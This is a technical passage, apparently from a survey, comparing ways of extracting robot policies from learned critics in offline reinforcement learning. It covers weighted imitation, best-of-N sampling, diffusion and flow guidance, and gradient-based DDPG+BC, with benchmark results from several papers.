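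If a few real trials are possible, the number of settings tried also affects the comparison between methods. Suppose every setting is equally good and the measured scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of three scores will be about 4.2 points above the true mean, and the best of nine about 7.4. A method with more settings to try can therefore look better when it isn't. Giving each method the same number of trials, as the sensitivity study did, removes this advantage. The selected policy still needs fresh trials to remove the luck from its score.

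Comparing XQL with Quantile Q-learning is informative because they were tuned by different amounts. XQL's 16-point loss on the mazes is an estimate of how much its published performance depended on choosing a temperature for each log. Quantile Q-learning uses a single setting, which is closer to what an offline user could do, although its designers could still see how it performed on these benchmarks. Some diffusion policies let the user change β after training, which avoids retraining for each value, but someone still has to run the policy to find the best one.

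## Applying the weights in diffusion and flow policies

Diffusion and flow policies build an action gradually out of random noise. As *ReGuide* (2026) describes for diffusion policies, generation starts from a sample of Gaussian noise, and a network removes the noise over a series of steps. To train a flow network, one mixes a recorded action a₀ with Gaussian noise ε,

a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + tε,

and teaches the network to predict a₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. (Diffusion models use other mixtures and often predict the noise, but one prediction can be converted into the other.) Many recorded actions could have produced the same a_t, so the network learns an average over them. This sounds like the Gaussian's failure with two modes, but here the average narrows as the noise falls. If half the recorded actions are −1 and half are +1, the average recorded action behind a given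 a_t is tanh((1 − t)a_t/t²). For a_t = 0.2, that is 0.38 when t = 0.5 and 0.999 when t = 0.2, so the later steps commit to one mode. In *DynaGuide* (2025), the pretrained policy supplies the modes and a separate guidance gradient selects one of them.

A model like this imitates μ. To sample from μ exp(βQ) instead, one can apply the critic after or during generation, in the training loss, or through a label that the network learns to respond to.

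### Drawing several actions and choosing among them

This approach leaves the model of the data alone:

1. Train a diffusion or flow model to imitate the recorded actions.
2. In the current state, draw N actions from it.
3. Evaluate each one with the critic.
4. Pick one with probability proportional to exp(βQ), or simply take the highest-valued one (*best-of-N* sampling).

The weighted pick in step 4 follows π_β when N is large, but for any finite N, no choice of β can raise an action's probability by more than a factor of N. This is because the policy can only take an action that is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times the action's probability in a single draw. Exponential weights can raise it by a factor of up to exp(β(Q_max − Q_min)). The two limits are equal when β(Q_max − Q_min) = ln N, which is only about 3.5 for N = 32.

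In the twisting example, where the behaviour policy twists 1% of the time and the critic wrongly rates twisting highest, best-of-N gives:

| N | Probability of twisting | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.28 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 1.68 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 1.79 |
| 32 | 27.5% | 1.45 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.73 |

The return peaks at N = 8, above the 1.50 that exponential weights reach at their best β. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the values, so how much the critic overrates twisting makes no difference. But a large N, like a large β, makes the policy almost always choose the action the critic rates highest, even when that rating is too high.

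Increasing N is also an inefficient substitute for increasing β, because the number of draws needed grows much faster than the gain. When values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of 4 draws is on average 1.03σ above the mean and the best of 32 is 2.07σ above it. Exponential weights achieve the same gains with β = 1.03/σ and 2.07/σ. A gain of 3σ requires either β = 3/σ or more than 400 draws for every action the robot takes.

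*Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports how much resampling adds to Diffusion-QL, which trains its policy using the critic's gradient and then resamples among 50 candidate actions using their estimated values. On nine locomotion datasets, Diffusion-QL averaged 86.3 with 50 candidates and 75.6 with one. The gain was largest on data collected while a Hopper policy was training, where the score rose from 63.1 to 100.7. On six ant mazes, resampling made little difference (25.8 against 26.5), probably because few of the candidates were good or because the critic's estimates didn't distinguish the good ones from the rest.

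In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, Zhou and Levine (2026) varied N in best-of-N sampling from a cloned flow policy. On 20 manipulation tasks with play data, collected by scripted robots pursuing random goals, best-of-N with a large enough N slightly beat their own method and everything else they tested. On six tasks with near-expert demonstrations, it did worse than their method at every N they tried. Even N = 4 took much more computation per action than their method.

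### Guiding the denoising with a learned energy

Instead of generating many actions and discarding most of them, one can steer a single action while it is still noisy. Suppose we had samples from π_β and added noise to them. The density of the noisy actions would be

π_t(a_t|s) = ∫ p(a_t|a₀) μ(a₀|s) exp(βQ(s,a₀)) da₀ / Z(s) = μ_t(a_t|s) × E[exp(βQ(s,a₀)) | a_t] / Z(s),

where μ_t is the density of noisy actions from the behaviour policy, and the expectation is over the recorded actions that could have produced a_t. A diffusion model learns the gradient of ln μ_t, known as the *score*. To sample from π_β, it therefore needs one extra term, the gradient of

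E_t(s,a_t) = ln E[exp(βQ(s,a₀)) | a_t],

which Lu and colleagues call the *intermediate energy*. Z(s) doesn't depend on the action, so it drops out.

Using the gradient of βQ at a_t instead would reuse the existing critic, but that critic was trained on clean actions, and a_t may be mostly noise. Even a perfect critic would give the value of a_t itself, not of the clean actions it may become. In the obstacle example, a noisy action of 0 may still become a left turn or a right turn. Q(s,0) is the value of driving into the obstacle, and the gradient of Q there needn't point towards the better side.

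Two common approximations avoid evaluating the critic at a_t. One uses the critic's value for the average clean action behind a_t, which here is again the obstacle. The other uses the average value, βE[Q(s,a₀) | a_t], and is accurate only when β is small or little noise is left. To see how large the second approximation's error can be, suppose the two modes have values 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that a_t came from the better one. The exact energy is then ln(1 − p + pe^β). The table gives the slope of each energy with respect to p at β = 3, where a larger slope means a stronger pull towards the better mode. The last column uses 3 times the exact energy for β = 1.

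| p | Exact energy | Average value | Energy for β = 1, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0 | 3 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 3 | 1.9 |

The total pull between p = 0 and p = 1 is 3 in every column, but the exact energy applies most of it when the action is about to settle into the worse mode. The exact energy is the same kind of log-average-exponential that overvalued lucky returns in AWR. It is correct here because the uncertainty is about which action will be sampled, which the sampler can still influence, and not about luck after the action.

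The exact energy has no closed form, so Lu and colleagues train a network f to predict it:

1. Train a diffusion model of the recorded actions.
2. For each state in the log, generate K actions from the model. The log usually has only one action per state, and the training needs several to compare.
3. Compute each action's share of the total exp(βQ) over the K actions.
4. Add noise to the K actions and train f so that the shares of exp(f) match the shares from step 3.
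5. At run time, add the gradient of f to the diffusion model's score.

They call this *contrastive energy prediction*. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a version of the loss without the division in step 3 learns exactly the right gradient. They divide anyway because a spike in Q would otherwise destabilise training, but this introduces a bias that shrinks as K grows.

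In two-dimensional tests at several values of β, their guidance reproduced the target distribution better than both approximations, especially at large β. Their offline method, QGPO, generates only one action per step and averaged 86.6 on the locomotion logs and 78.3 on the mazes. SfBC, which resamples among 32 candidates, averaged 75.6 and 74.2. The two methods also learn their critics differently, so guidance may not explain the whole gap.

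Users can also multiply the guidance by a scale at run time, but this doesn't give the same result as retraining with a different β, as the last column of the table shows. Tripling the energy for β = 1 gives a pull of 5.1 at p = 1%, while the exact energy for β = 3 gives 16. Zhang, Zhang and Gu (2025) make this point more generally in *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The energy network also slows action selection, because every denoising step needs its gradient. In their timings, QGPO took 75 milliseconds per action, compared with 56 for a diffusion policy with the weights built in and 27 for a flow policy.

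### Weighting the training loss

To build the weights in, Zhang and colleagues multiply each action's flow-matching loss by its exponential weight:

E[ (exp(βQ(s,a₀)) / Z(s)) × ‖v(a_t,t,s) − (a₀ − ε)‖² ].

This is weighted imitation with a different model. The weight depends only on the clean action, but it changes the average that the network learns at every noise level. In the two-mode example, with values 0 and 1, the average clean action behind a_t changes from tanh((1 − t)a_t/t²) to

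tanh((1 − t)a_t/t² + β/2).

At t = 1, where a_t is pure noise, this equals tanh(β/2), the same mean as the single Gaussian. As t falls, the first term comes to dominate and the action moves to one of the modes, reaching the better one e^β times as often as the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that the weighted loss, which needs no energy network, gives exactly μ exp(βQ) in general, again assuming unlimited data and a flexible enough network.

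Their offline algorithm, QIPO (Q-weighted iterative policy optimization), applies the weights repeatedly:

1. Train a flow or diffusion policy on the recorded actions, and train a critic.
2. For each state, generate 16 actions from the policy and add the recorded one.
3. Give each of the 17 actions its share of the total exp(βQ).
4. Train the policy on these actions with those weights.
5. After ten epochs, generate new actions from the improved policy and return to step 3.

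Suppose the policy fits its target exactly each time and Q stays fixed. The first round gives π₁ ∝ μ exp(βQ). The second starts from π₁, so it gives π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(βQ) ∝ μ exp(2βQ). After k rounds,

π_k ∝ μ exp(kβQ).

A modest β therefore compounds. In the earlier example with pressing, sliding and lifting, β = 1 gives lifting a probability of 20% after one round, 51% after three and 98% after ten. (This treats all 17 actions as draws from the latest policy. The recorded action stays in the set in every round, which should hold the policy back slightly.)

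Compounding the weights over several rounds eases the shortage of effective samples. If the values are normal with standard deviation σ, a single round at βσ = 3 leaves an effective sample size of 0.01% of the actions. Six rounds at βσ = 0.5 aim at the same distribution, but each leaves 78%, because the policy generates new actions near the good ones before the next round. Several rounds can also raise an action's probability by more than a single round can. Training on 17 actions with these weights has the same expected loss as drawing 17, picking one by its weight and imitating it, so one round can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most 17.

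But the generated actions add no new information about the task, and critic errors grow with kβ as they would with one large β. With β = 0.5 in the twisting example, three rounds bring the true return to 1.50, close to its peak, and ten rounds lower it to 0.33.

The number of rounds therefore matters as much as β. QIPO trains for 100 epochs, or ten rounds, so its usual β = 3 has a nominal final value of 30. The table compares β = 3 with β = 10, which ends at 100, for the diffusion version.

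| Data | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine locomotion logs, average | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.1 | 103.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| Six ant mazes, average | 75.6 | 80.8 |
| Large maze, play data | 73.3 | 62.7 |
| Large maze, diverse data | 40.5 | 59.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to β. The averages support this, but scores on the large mazes shift by 10 to 20 points in opposite directions, with standard deviations of 11 and 20 between seeds at β = 3. They also evaluated every five epochs and reported the best score, so each run could in effect stop at its own best kβ. More frequent renewal, which raises kβ faster, generally helped, and generating 32 or 64 actions per state instead of 16 helped slightly.

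In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used the same weights to favour a chemical property in generated molecules. The property's average, in standard deviations, was −0.22 at β = 0, 0.41 at β = 1 and 1.70 at both β = 3 and β = 10. They normalise the weights within each training batch, so this plateau may come from the same kind of cap. The data may also have contained few molecules with higher values.

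Weighting the loss normally fixes β at training time. Zhang and colleagues also tried feeding β to the network as an input and drawing it at random for each batch. A single network trained this way worked about as well across a range of β as separately trained networks, though they tested this only on two-dimensional examples.

### Strengthening a label at run time

A network can also learn what good actions look like from labels, and the user can exaggerate the effect of the label later. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, adapt this from image generation, where it is called *classifier-free guidance*. Their method, CFGRL, works as follows:

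1. Label each recorded action 1 if its advantage is at least zero, and 0 otherwise.
2. Train one flow network on all the records with the label as an input, hiding the label 10% of the time.
3. At run time, compute the direction v₁ with label 1 and the direction v with no label.
4. Move along v + w(v₁ − v), where w is the guidance weight.

At w = 0 the policy clones the behaviour in the data, and at w = 1 it imitates the actions labelled good. If f(A) is the probability that an action with advantage A gets label 1, guidance is meant to sample actions in proportion to μ × f(A)^w. If f(A) were proportional to exp(A), this would be the exponentially weighted policy with β = w. Training weights every record equally, so a high w doesn't reduce the effective sample size.

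With a yes/no label, however, f is either 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing and the ideal target is the same for every w above zero. In the example with three actions, the target drops pressing and keeps sliding and lifting in their original 3:1 ratio, for a return of 1.63. No w would make lifting more likely than sliding. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this but find that w matters in practice. The noisy steps are probably the reason. If a share p of the clean actions behind a_t are good, the exact factor is p, while guidance applies p^w. A large w therefore pushes the action towards regions where nearly all actions are good, which isn't the same as favouring the best actions.

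With an IQL critic and the best of five values of w between 1 and 3, CFGRL beat a diffusion policy trained with advantage weights on 14 of 17 simulated tasks and tied on one. The margins were often smaller than the variation between the four seeds. Return rose with w up to a point and then fell.

CFGRL also needs no critic when the task is to reach a goal. The network learns to imitate the data both with and without a state reached later in the same attempt as an input. The guided policy is μ × p(g|s,a)^w, where p(g|s,a) is the discounted chance of reaching goal g after taking action a in state s. This is exponential weighting with ln p(g|s,a) as the value and w as β. The table gives success rates in per cent.

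| Task | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze, point robot | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Medium maze, four-legged robot | 15 | 42 | 53 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 1 | 13 | 37 |
| Maze with teleports, point robot | 0 | 46 | 41 |
| Moving two cubes, from images | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Average of all 24 tasks | 2.6 | 16.6 | 22.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from giving the network the goal. Raising w to 3 usually helps further, but the best weight appears to be lower on a few tasks. The two declines in the table are within the variation between seeds. A version with two levels of control had a larger decline, with success in a large maze falling from 75% to 57%.

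Zhou and Levine replace the yes/no label with the advantage itself, so that the network can distinguish good actions from excellent ones. Simply asking such a network for a high advantage doesn't work well, for two reasons. The network largely ignores the request. In their tests on 20 tasks, changing the requested advantage altered the action less than half as much as changing the initial noise did, and success was about the same whatever advantage they requested. Ordinary guidance has a different flaw. If the label y is the advantage plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_y, it aims at

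μ × exp(−w(y − A)²/(2σ_y²)).

A request for an advantage of 1 therefore counts against an action with an advantage of 2 as much as against one with 0.

Their method, *Advantage Guidance*, changes both training and sampling:

1. Train an unconditional flow policy on the data, and a second network that adds an advantage-dependent correction to it.
2. For each recorded action, generate seven more in the same state, estimate all eight advantages with the critic and standardise them within the state.
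3. Train the correction on all eight actions, each with its own advantage as the label.
4. At run time, follow the unconditional policy plus w times the difference between the corrections for a high label y₊ and a low label y₋.

Taking the difference removes the flaw in ordinary guidance, because the A² terms cancel:

−(y₊ − A)²/(2σ_y²) + (y₋ − A)²/(2σ_y²) = (y₊ − y₋)A/σ_y² + a constant.

The target is then μ exp(βA) with β = w(y₊ − y₋)/σ_y². Zhou and Levine write β for the temperature. The derivation holds for clean actions, and Zhou and Levine treat applying it at noisy steps as an approximation.

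That β can't be taken literally. With their settings of ±1 for the labels and 0.1 for σ_y, guidance weights of 1 to 2.5 correspond to a β of 200 to 500 on standardised advantages. At β = 200, an action a tenth of a standard deviation better than another would get e²⁰ times the exponential weight, so the policy would nearly always take the best action within the data's support. They also report that σ_y = 0 works well, but the formula then gives an infinite β. The guidance weight is best understood as an adjustable strength with no fixed conversion to β.

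The table compares percentage success rates for flow policies that share the same critic. "Weighted loss" multiplies the flow loss by exponential advantage weights capped at 100.

| Tasks | Weighted loss | Requested advantage only | CFGRL | Advantage Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube, play data | 87.9 | 91.8 | 84.9 | 94.9 |
| Two cubes, play data | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 7.9 |
| Scene, play data | 84.7 | 91.5 | 92.9 | 86.0 |
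| Puzzle, play data | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 79.3 |
| One block, demonstrations | 61.6 | 73.5 | 77.9 | 95.9 |
| Two blocks, demonstrations | 35.4 | 61.8 | 76.5 | 91.4 |
| Chamber, demonstrations | 39.5 | 46.3 | 61.8 | 73.3 |

Advantage Guidance did best in six of the seven rows and was the only method to make real progress on the puzzle. The exception was Scene, where it succeeded 38% of the time on one of the five tasks, about half the rate of the weighted loss. Much of the benefit seems to come from training. On play data, using ordinary guidance or just requesting a high advantage worked about as well as the difference of labels with the same trained network. On demonstrations, the difference of labels worked much better, and requesting a very high advantage sharply reduced success, probably because the data contain no such actions.

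Success usually falls when the guidance weight is too large. On play data, the best weights for Advantage Guidance were between 1 and 2.5, in a tested range of 0 to 4. On two of the six demonstration tasks, the best weight was 4, the highest tested, so a larger weight may work better. CFGRL's best weights ranged from 2 to 15. Trying a new weight takes no retraining, though Zhou and Levine still chose theirs by running the policies.

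### Unrecorded actions from the model itself

All four approaches replace μ with a model of it, which may give some probability to actions that μ excludes. One cause is taking too few denoising steps. When a flow policy takes T equal steps, the last one lands exactly on the average of the clean actions that could lie behind a_t. If the action hasn't yet committed to a mode, that average lies between the modes. For recorded actions at −1 and +1 in equal numbers, and a network that has learned the directions perfectly, the share of generated actions in the gap is:

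| Denoising steps | Actions between −0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.01% |

A single Gaussian put 38% of its actions in the gap between the modes, so two sampling steps do no better. Diffusion-QL uses five steps, Zhou and Levine ten, and QGPO 15, though their samplers differ. Real networks should do worse than the table suggests, because the correct direction changes steeply between the modes near the end of sampling, and a network that smooths out this change leaves more actions in the gap. No number of steps removes all the actions from the gap, for the same reason as with LAPO's decoder.

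A few stray actions hardly matter in a cloned policy, but they matter more when a critic that may overrate them selects among the model's outputs. If 1% of the generated actions are strays that the critic rates above everything else, best-of-50 picks one 39% of the time. Best-of-N can raise an action's probability by at most a factor of N, whereas exponential weights can raise it far more at a high β. Renewing the policy makes this worse, since each round of QIPO trains on the strays that scored well in the previous round.

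Guidance can itself produce actions outside the data, because it extrapolates. In the two-mode example with only +1 labelled good, the unlabelled average at pure noise is 0 and the labelled average is +1, so a weight of 3 aims the first step at 3, far outside the data. Later steps correct this in this example because the modes are sharp and the labelled and unlabelled directions soon agree. When good and bad actions lie close together, the directions differ for longer, which may be one reason large weights fail.

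QGPO, QIPO and Advantage Guidance also use the critic to evaluate generated actions during training. Advantage Guidance trains its critic with IQL, but then uses it to label seven generated actions for every recorded one. QGPO and QIPO also use generated actions in the critic's targets, which brings back the feedback loop that IQL avoids.

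## Weighted imitation compared with following the critic's gradient

Weighted imitation uses the critic to decide how strongly to copy each recorded action. Its main rival uses the critic to change the policy's own action, by moving it in whichever direction raises the estimated value. The usual form is DDPG+BC, which combines an older method called deep deterministic policy gradient with behaviour cloning. It maximises

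E[Q(s, m(s)) + c ln π(a|s)],

where m(s) is the policy's average action in state s and a is the recorded one. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy network outputs m(s) for a logged state.
2. The critic evaluates m(s), and differentiating it gives the slope of Q with respect to each part of the action.
3. The policy's parameters change so that m(s) moves uphill.
4. The imitation term pulls m(s) back towards the recorded action.

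The coefficient c plays the opposite role to β: increasing it moves the policy from mostly following the critic to cloning the data. Like β, c depends on the reward scale, so if the rewards are multiplied by 10, c must be too to keep the same balance. TD3+BC has the same structure.

### How far each method can reach

Suppose the policy is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the recorded actions in some state average ā. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

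m = ā + Q′(m)/c,

where Q′ is the critic's slope. For weighted imitation, suppose the recorded actions are normally distributed with variance σ² and the critic is a straight line with slope g. The weighted average is then ā + βσ²g, while DDPG+BC gives ā + g/c. The two agree if c = 1/(βσ²), so with unlimited data of this kind they could reach the same actions.

With limited data, weighted imitation can't always reach the same action as DDPG+BC. If ā = 0, σ = 0.2 and g = 1, reaching an action of 0.8 requires β = 20 for weighted imitation and c = 1.25 for DDPG+BC. But 0.8 is four standard deviations above the average, and only about one record in 32,000 is that high. If the log has 100 records from similar states, the highest action will typically be about 0.5, and no weighted average of the logged actions can exceed it. DDPG+BC still goes to 0.8, relying on the critic's slope in a region without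 data. That action is better than anything in the log if the true value keeps rising there, but it overshoots into a low-value region if the value drops off at 0.6.

The imitation term only penalises the policy for making recorded actions unlikely, so the policy can still choose unrecorded ones. In the misplaced-brick example, suppose the policy can choose any probabilities over a few discrete actions, and the critic also gives a value of 8 to twisting, which nobody has recorded in this state. The policy that maximises Σ πQ + c Σ μ ln π never twists while c is above about 4.3, but at c = 2 it presses 27% of the time, slides 20% and twists 53%. The exponentially weighted policy π_β never twists, whatever the value of β.

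A Gaussian policy has trouble with separate groups of actions under either method. In the earlier obstacle example, half the recorded actions are −1 and half are +1, with advantages of 0 and 1. A critic trained only on those actions might fit a straight line between them, with a slope of 0.5. DDPG+BC then gives m = 0.5/c. At c = 1, m is 0.5, in the middle of the obstacle. At c = 0.5 it is 1, and at c = 0.25 it is 2, well past the data. The weighted average also passes through the gap as β rises, but it never goes past 1.

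### A comparison over 15,488 training runs

Park and colleagues framed the debate by asking whether offline reinforcement learning is limited more by its critics or by the way policies use them. They compared AWR, DDPG+BC and best-of-N sampling from a behavior-cloned policy. They used only in-sample critics so that they could extract several policies from the same critic.

The experiments covered eight simulated tasks with two critics each, for 16 settings. One critic was IQL. The other estimated the behaviour policy's values, using one-step learning or, for two of the goal-reaching tasks, the contrastive method CRL. In every setting, the amounts of data for the critic and for the policy varied independently, with eight random seeds per combination, for a total of 15,488 runs. The scores below are averages over all the data sizes.

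| Task | IQL critic: AWR | IQL critic: DDPG+BC | Behaviour critic: AWR | Behaviour critic: DDPG+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze, any goal | 51 | 58 | 37 | 58 |
| Large ant maze, fixed goal | 12 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 86 | 79 | 83 |
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 94 | 193 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 78 | 131 |
| Hopper, medium data | 53 | 52 | 56 | 61 |
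| Walker2d, medium data | 73 | 81 | 79 | 84 |
| Moving objects, from images | 23 | 20 | 13 | 16 |

DDPG+BC did at least as well as AWR in 15 of the 16 settings, counting the one-point difference on Hopper as a tie. The exception was the task of moving objects using image observations, with an IQL critic. On the exploratory walker data, changing the critic changed the scores by at most 5 points, while changing the extraction method changed them by more than 90.

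The size of DDPG+BC's advantage over AWR depends heavily on the data, however. The average rises from 86 with AWR to 154 with DDPG+BC on the four exploratory settings, but only from 46 to 51 on the other twelve. The exploratory logs came from agents that sought out novelty and ignored the task, so they contain a wide variety of actions but few good ones.

Varying the data also showed how well each method uses its critic. On the ant maze with any goal, AWR improved with more policy data at every β, but better critics helped it little. With a small c, DDPG+BC depended mostly on the critic's data, and with a large c mostly on the policy's. At c = 1 it did well throughout, even with the smallest log of 100,000 steps. On the exploratory walker data, AWR stayed poor even at β = 100. (If the code capped the weights, as IQL's usually does, that setting would be close to a binary filter, so it may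 not be as extreme as it sounds.)

### Three explanations

Park and colleagues first point to the range of actions each policy takes. On the exploratory walker data, AWR's actions clustered around the centre of the allowed range, while DDPG+BC's spread much further. This is consistent with averaging, but it partly reflects the choice of policy. They used Gaussians of fixed width, so the mean of AWR's policy was a weighted average of the actions in the data. A diffusion or flow policy wouldn't be forced to average in the same way.

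Their second explanation is that a high β leaves a small effective sample size. They trained AWR at β = 3 on the 100,000-step maze log and found severe overfitting, with the loss falling on the training data and rising on held-out data. DDPG+BC gives every record equal weight, so it avoids this problem. The evidence is direct, but it comes from one small log. The scores in the table already use the best β for each amount of data, so AWR could avoid overfitting there by using a lower β, though it would then favour good actions less.

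These two explanations are connected, more strongly so for robots with more joints. Suppose the logged actions are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in each joint, and the critic's value increases linearly with each joint's action. Moving the weighted average of one joint's action, a, to 0.8 takes weights of about exp(5a), which leave an effective sample size of tanh(5)/5, or 20% of the log. Doing this for six joints at once leaves 0.2⁶, or 0.0064%. In a log of 10 million steps, the size of the exploratory logs, that is equivalent to about 640 records, spread over every posture the robot was in. Weighted imitation needs records in which all six joints took good actions at the same time, whereas the gradient method needs only the critic's slope for each joint, which every record helps to estimate.

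The third explanation is that an expressive network trained with positive weights can end up doing plain cloning. Park and colleagues argue for this in theory but don't isolate the effect in an experiment, so it has the weakest support of the three.

### Is weighted imitation ever the better choice?

Park and colleagues advise readers not to use weighted imitation and to "always use behavior-constrained policy gradient", regardless of the critic. This advice is well supported as a default for simulated robots with broad data, but it goes too far as a universal rule. In their own results on the fixed-goal maze with an IQL critic, best-of-N scored 24 against 17 for DDPG+BC. They also considered only continuous actions. When actions are discrete, DDPG+BC has no straightforward definition, and a policy can be computed directly from Q.

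Tuning also matters. Park and colleagues ran the policies to choose the best of four values of β or c for each amount of data. This is fair to both methods, but someone with only logged data can't do it, and a bad c can make performance much worse, as in the TD3+BC sweep by Choi and colleagues.

A further experiment by Park and colleagues shows how much the safe distance varies. They took IQL policies trained with AWR and, at run time, nudged each action along the critic's gradient:

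a ← a + k × ∇Q(s,a).

This takes one extra line of code and improved the results on many tasks. But the step size k ranged from 0.0003 on the kitchen tasks to 1 on the exploratory logs. That range partly reflects the scale of the values, and presumably also how far the critic can be trusted beyond the data.

Following the critic's gradient can fail completely on logs with narrow coverage. In small-scale tests with IQL critics, it did better than AWR on a simple two-dimensional maze and on exploratory cheetah data, where the logs cover the range of actions densely. On an ant maze and a standard cheetah log with sparser coverage, it earned no reward, while AWR worked. Those tests apparently had no imitation term, which would explain why their ant-maze result differs from those of Park and colleagues. The method probably failed because the policy moved toward actions that the critic overvalued,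 though nobody measured this directly.

### Swapping the extraction method

In a follow-up to their 2026 study of AWR, Töpperwien and colleagues replaced AWR with DDPG+BC for the three learners that allow it. They again tried 64 settings per learner but drew new ones, so only the overall distributions are comparable. The last column gives the number of policy updates under DDPG+BC relative to AWR.

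| Task | Learner | Best success: AWR | Best success: DDPG+BC | Average success: AWR | Average success: DDPG+BC | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-M | GCIQL | 70% | 82% | 34% | 56% | 1.0× |
| | CRL | 83% | 99% | 67% | 87% | 3.5× |
| | QRL | 84% | 58% | 66% | 33% | 2.1× |
| Cube | GCIQL | 77% | 92% | 53% | 49% | 0.9× |
| | CRL | 28% | 35% | 12% | 13% | over 3× |
| | QRL | 18% | 12% | 7% | 4% | more |

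The cleanest comparison is GCIQL on AntMaze-M, where the amount of training was almost identical. Replacing AWR with DDPG+BC raised both the best and the average success there, and the share of settings near the best rose from 3% to 17%, so some of GCIQL's difficulty on that task came from AWR. On Cube, DDPG+BC improved GCIQL's best result with slightly less training, but it lowered the average and reduced the share of settings near the best from 28% to 9%. A user who can tune c by experiment would prefer DDPG+BC on Cube, but one who has to guess c might not.

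CRL's gain on AntMaze-M could come from the extra training. Töpperwien and colleagues checked for this on Cube by looking at CRL's results after 0.79 times as much training as AWR. CRL's best success rate was still higher, at 41% against 28%, but its average was not.

QRL did worse for a different reason. Its critic estimates the distance from a state to the goal and doesn't take an action as input, so it has no gradient with respect to the action. DDPG+BC has to get one through a learned model of how actions change the state, and errors in that model affect the policy. The fourth learner, GCIVL, has the same kind of critic and no such model, so it can't use DDPG+BC. It can use AWR, because weighted imitation needs only a score for each recorded step, such as the rise in V. With AWR it reached 91% on Cube, about the same as GCIQL's 92% with DDPG+BC.

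### Gradients through diffusion and flow policies

The gradient method is harder to use with diffusion and flow policies because they produce each action through several denoising steps in a row. Following the critic's gradient requires differentiating through all of these steps, as Diffusion-QL does, and this is slow and can be unstable.

More recent methods shorten the chain. In *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2026) train a flow policy, BFQ, that goes from noise to an action in one step. They start with very short jumps, which ordinary flow matching predicts accurately, then train each longer jump to match two shorter ones in succession, until one jump covers the whole path. The policy maximises the critic's value plus an imitation term, and the gradient passes through the network only once. They report higher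 scores than Diffusion-QL on standard benchmarks, with much faster training and action selection. However, the critic's targets use the policy's own actions, so critic errors can again feed back into training, and the imitation term has to limit this.

A flow policy trained this way doesn't always outperform a simple one trained with weights. Töpperwien and colleagues also ran flow Q-learning, an earlier one-step method, on AntMaze-M. Its best success rate was 55%, compared with 70% for GCIQL with AWR, although they tried only 32 settings and used a different training objective.

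Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026), in *OGPO*, compared several ways to improve a flow policy on three simulated manipulation tasks, with the same method of training the critic:

- Exponential weights on the flow-matching loss failed on all three tasks, even with a temperature tuned for each.
- Exponential weights on the likelihood of the whole denoising chain did better, especially when actions with negative advantages got no weight, but never fully solved the hardest precision task.
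- Differentiating the critic through the denoising steps often failed catastrophically.
- Updates based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO) did best. This method samples several actions, makes those with above-average values more likely and the rest less likely, and limits the size of each change.

PPO uses the critic's values but not its gradient. Patil and colleagues prefer this partly because the gradient can be inaccurate in tasks with a lot of contact, where a tiny movement determines whether a part slides in or jams. PPO also gives bad actions negative weights, which exponential weighting can't do. When they removed the negative weights, performance hardly changed on two tasks but got worse on the third, which involves two arms and many steps.

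These results come from online training, where the robot keeps collecting data that can reveal the critic's errors, so aggressive use of the critic is less risky than with a fixed dataset. Even so, the basic method exploited errors in its critic and failed to improve when the critic took images as input. Patil and colleagues made it more stable by adding imitation of successful attempts, or by ignoring any advantage to which the critics gave different signs.

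### Results on real robots

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, compared extraction methods on robots folding T-shirts and shorts. They used the same robot data to train a large vision-language-action model with AWR, with PPO and with their own method, which labels actions as good or bad much as CFGRL does. The AWR policy succeeded reasonably often but was slow. PPO needed a very tight limit on each update to stay stable, and with that limit it improved little. Both policies completed far fewer folds per hour than the one trained on labelled actions.

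This is evidence against AWR for large flow models, but it doesn't support following the critic's gradient, which Amin and colleagues didn't test. It is also evidence against PPO, which did best in the simulated comparison. One plausible reason for the difference is that PPO's updates work best on actions from the latest policy. Patil and colleagues could generate those freely by sampling new actions and scoring them with the critic, whereas Amin and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of demonstrations and the robots' own earlier attempts.

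Weighted imitation is still used on real robots when data is scarce. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught robots to search for hidden objects from a few imperfect demonstrations. During training, the critic used extra sensors, such as an object detector, that the policy would not have later. The policy then imitated recorded actions with exponential weights from this critic. Across eight tasks, it beat ordinary AWR and cloning. The paper doesn't compare it with a gradient method, so its results show that weighted imitation can work well in this setting, but not whether it is the best option.

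### Conditions that favour each method

Which method does better depends mostly on how widely the log covers the possible actions. If it contains a wide range of actions in most situations, the critic can learn how value changes with the action, and following its gradient can combine good features that never occurred together in one record. The exploratory logs are the clearest case. If the log contains only one narrow way of doing the task, the gradient away from those actions is mostly guesswork, so weighted imitation loses little by not following it.

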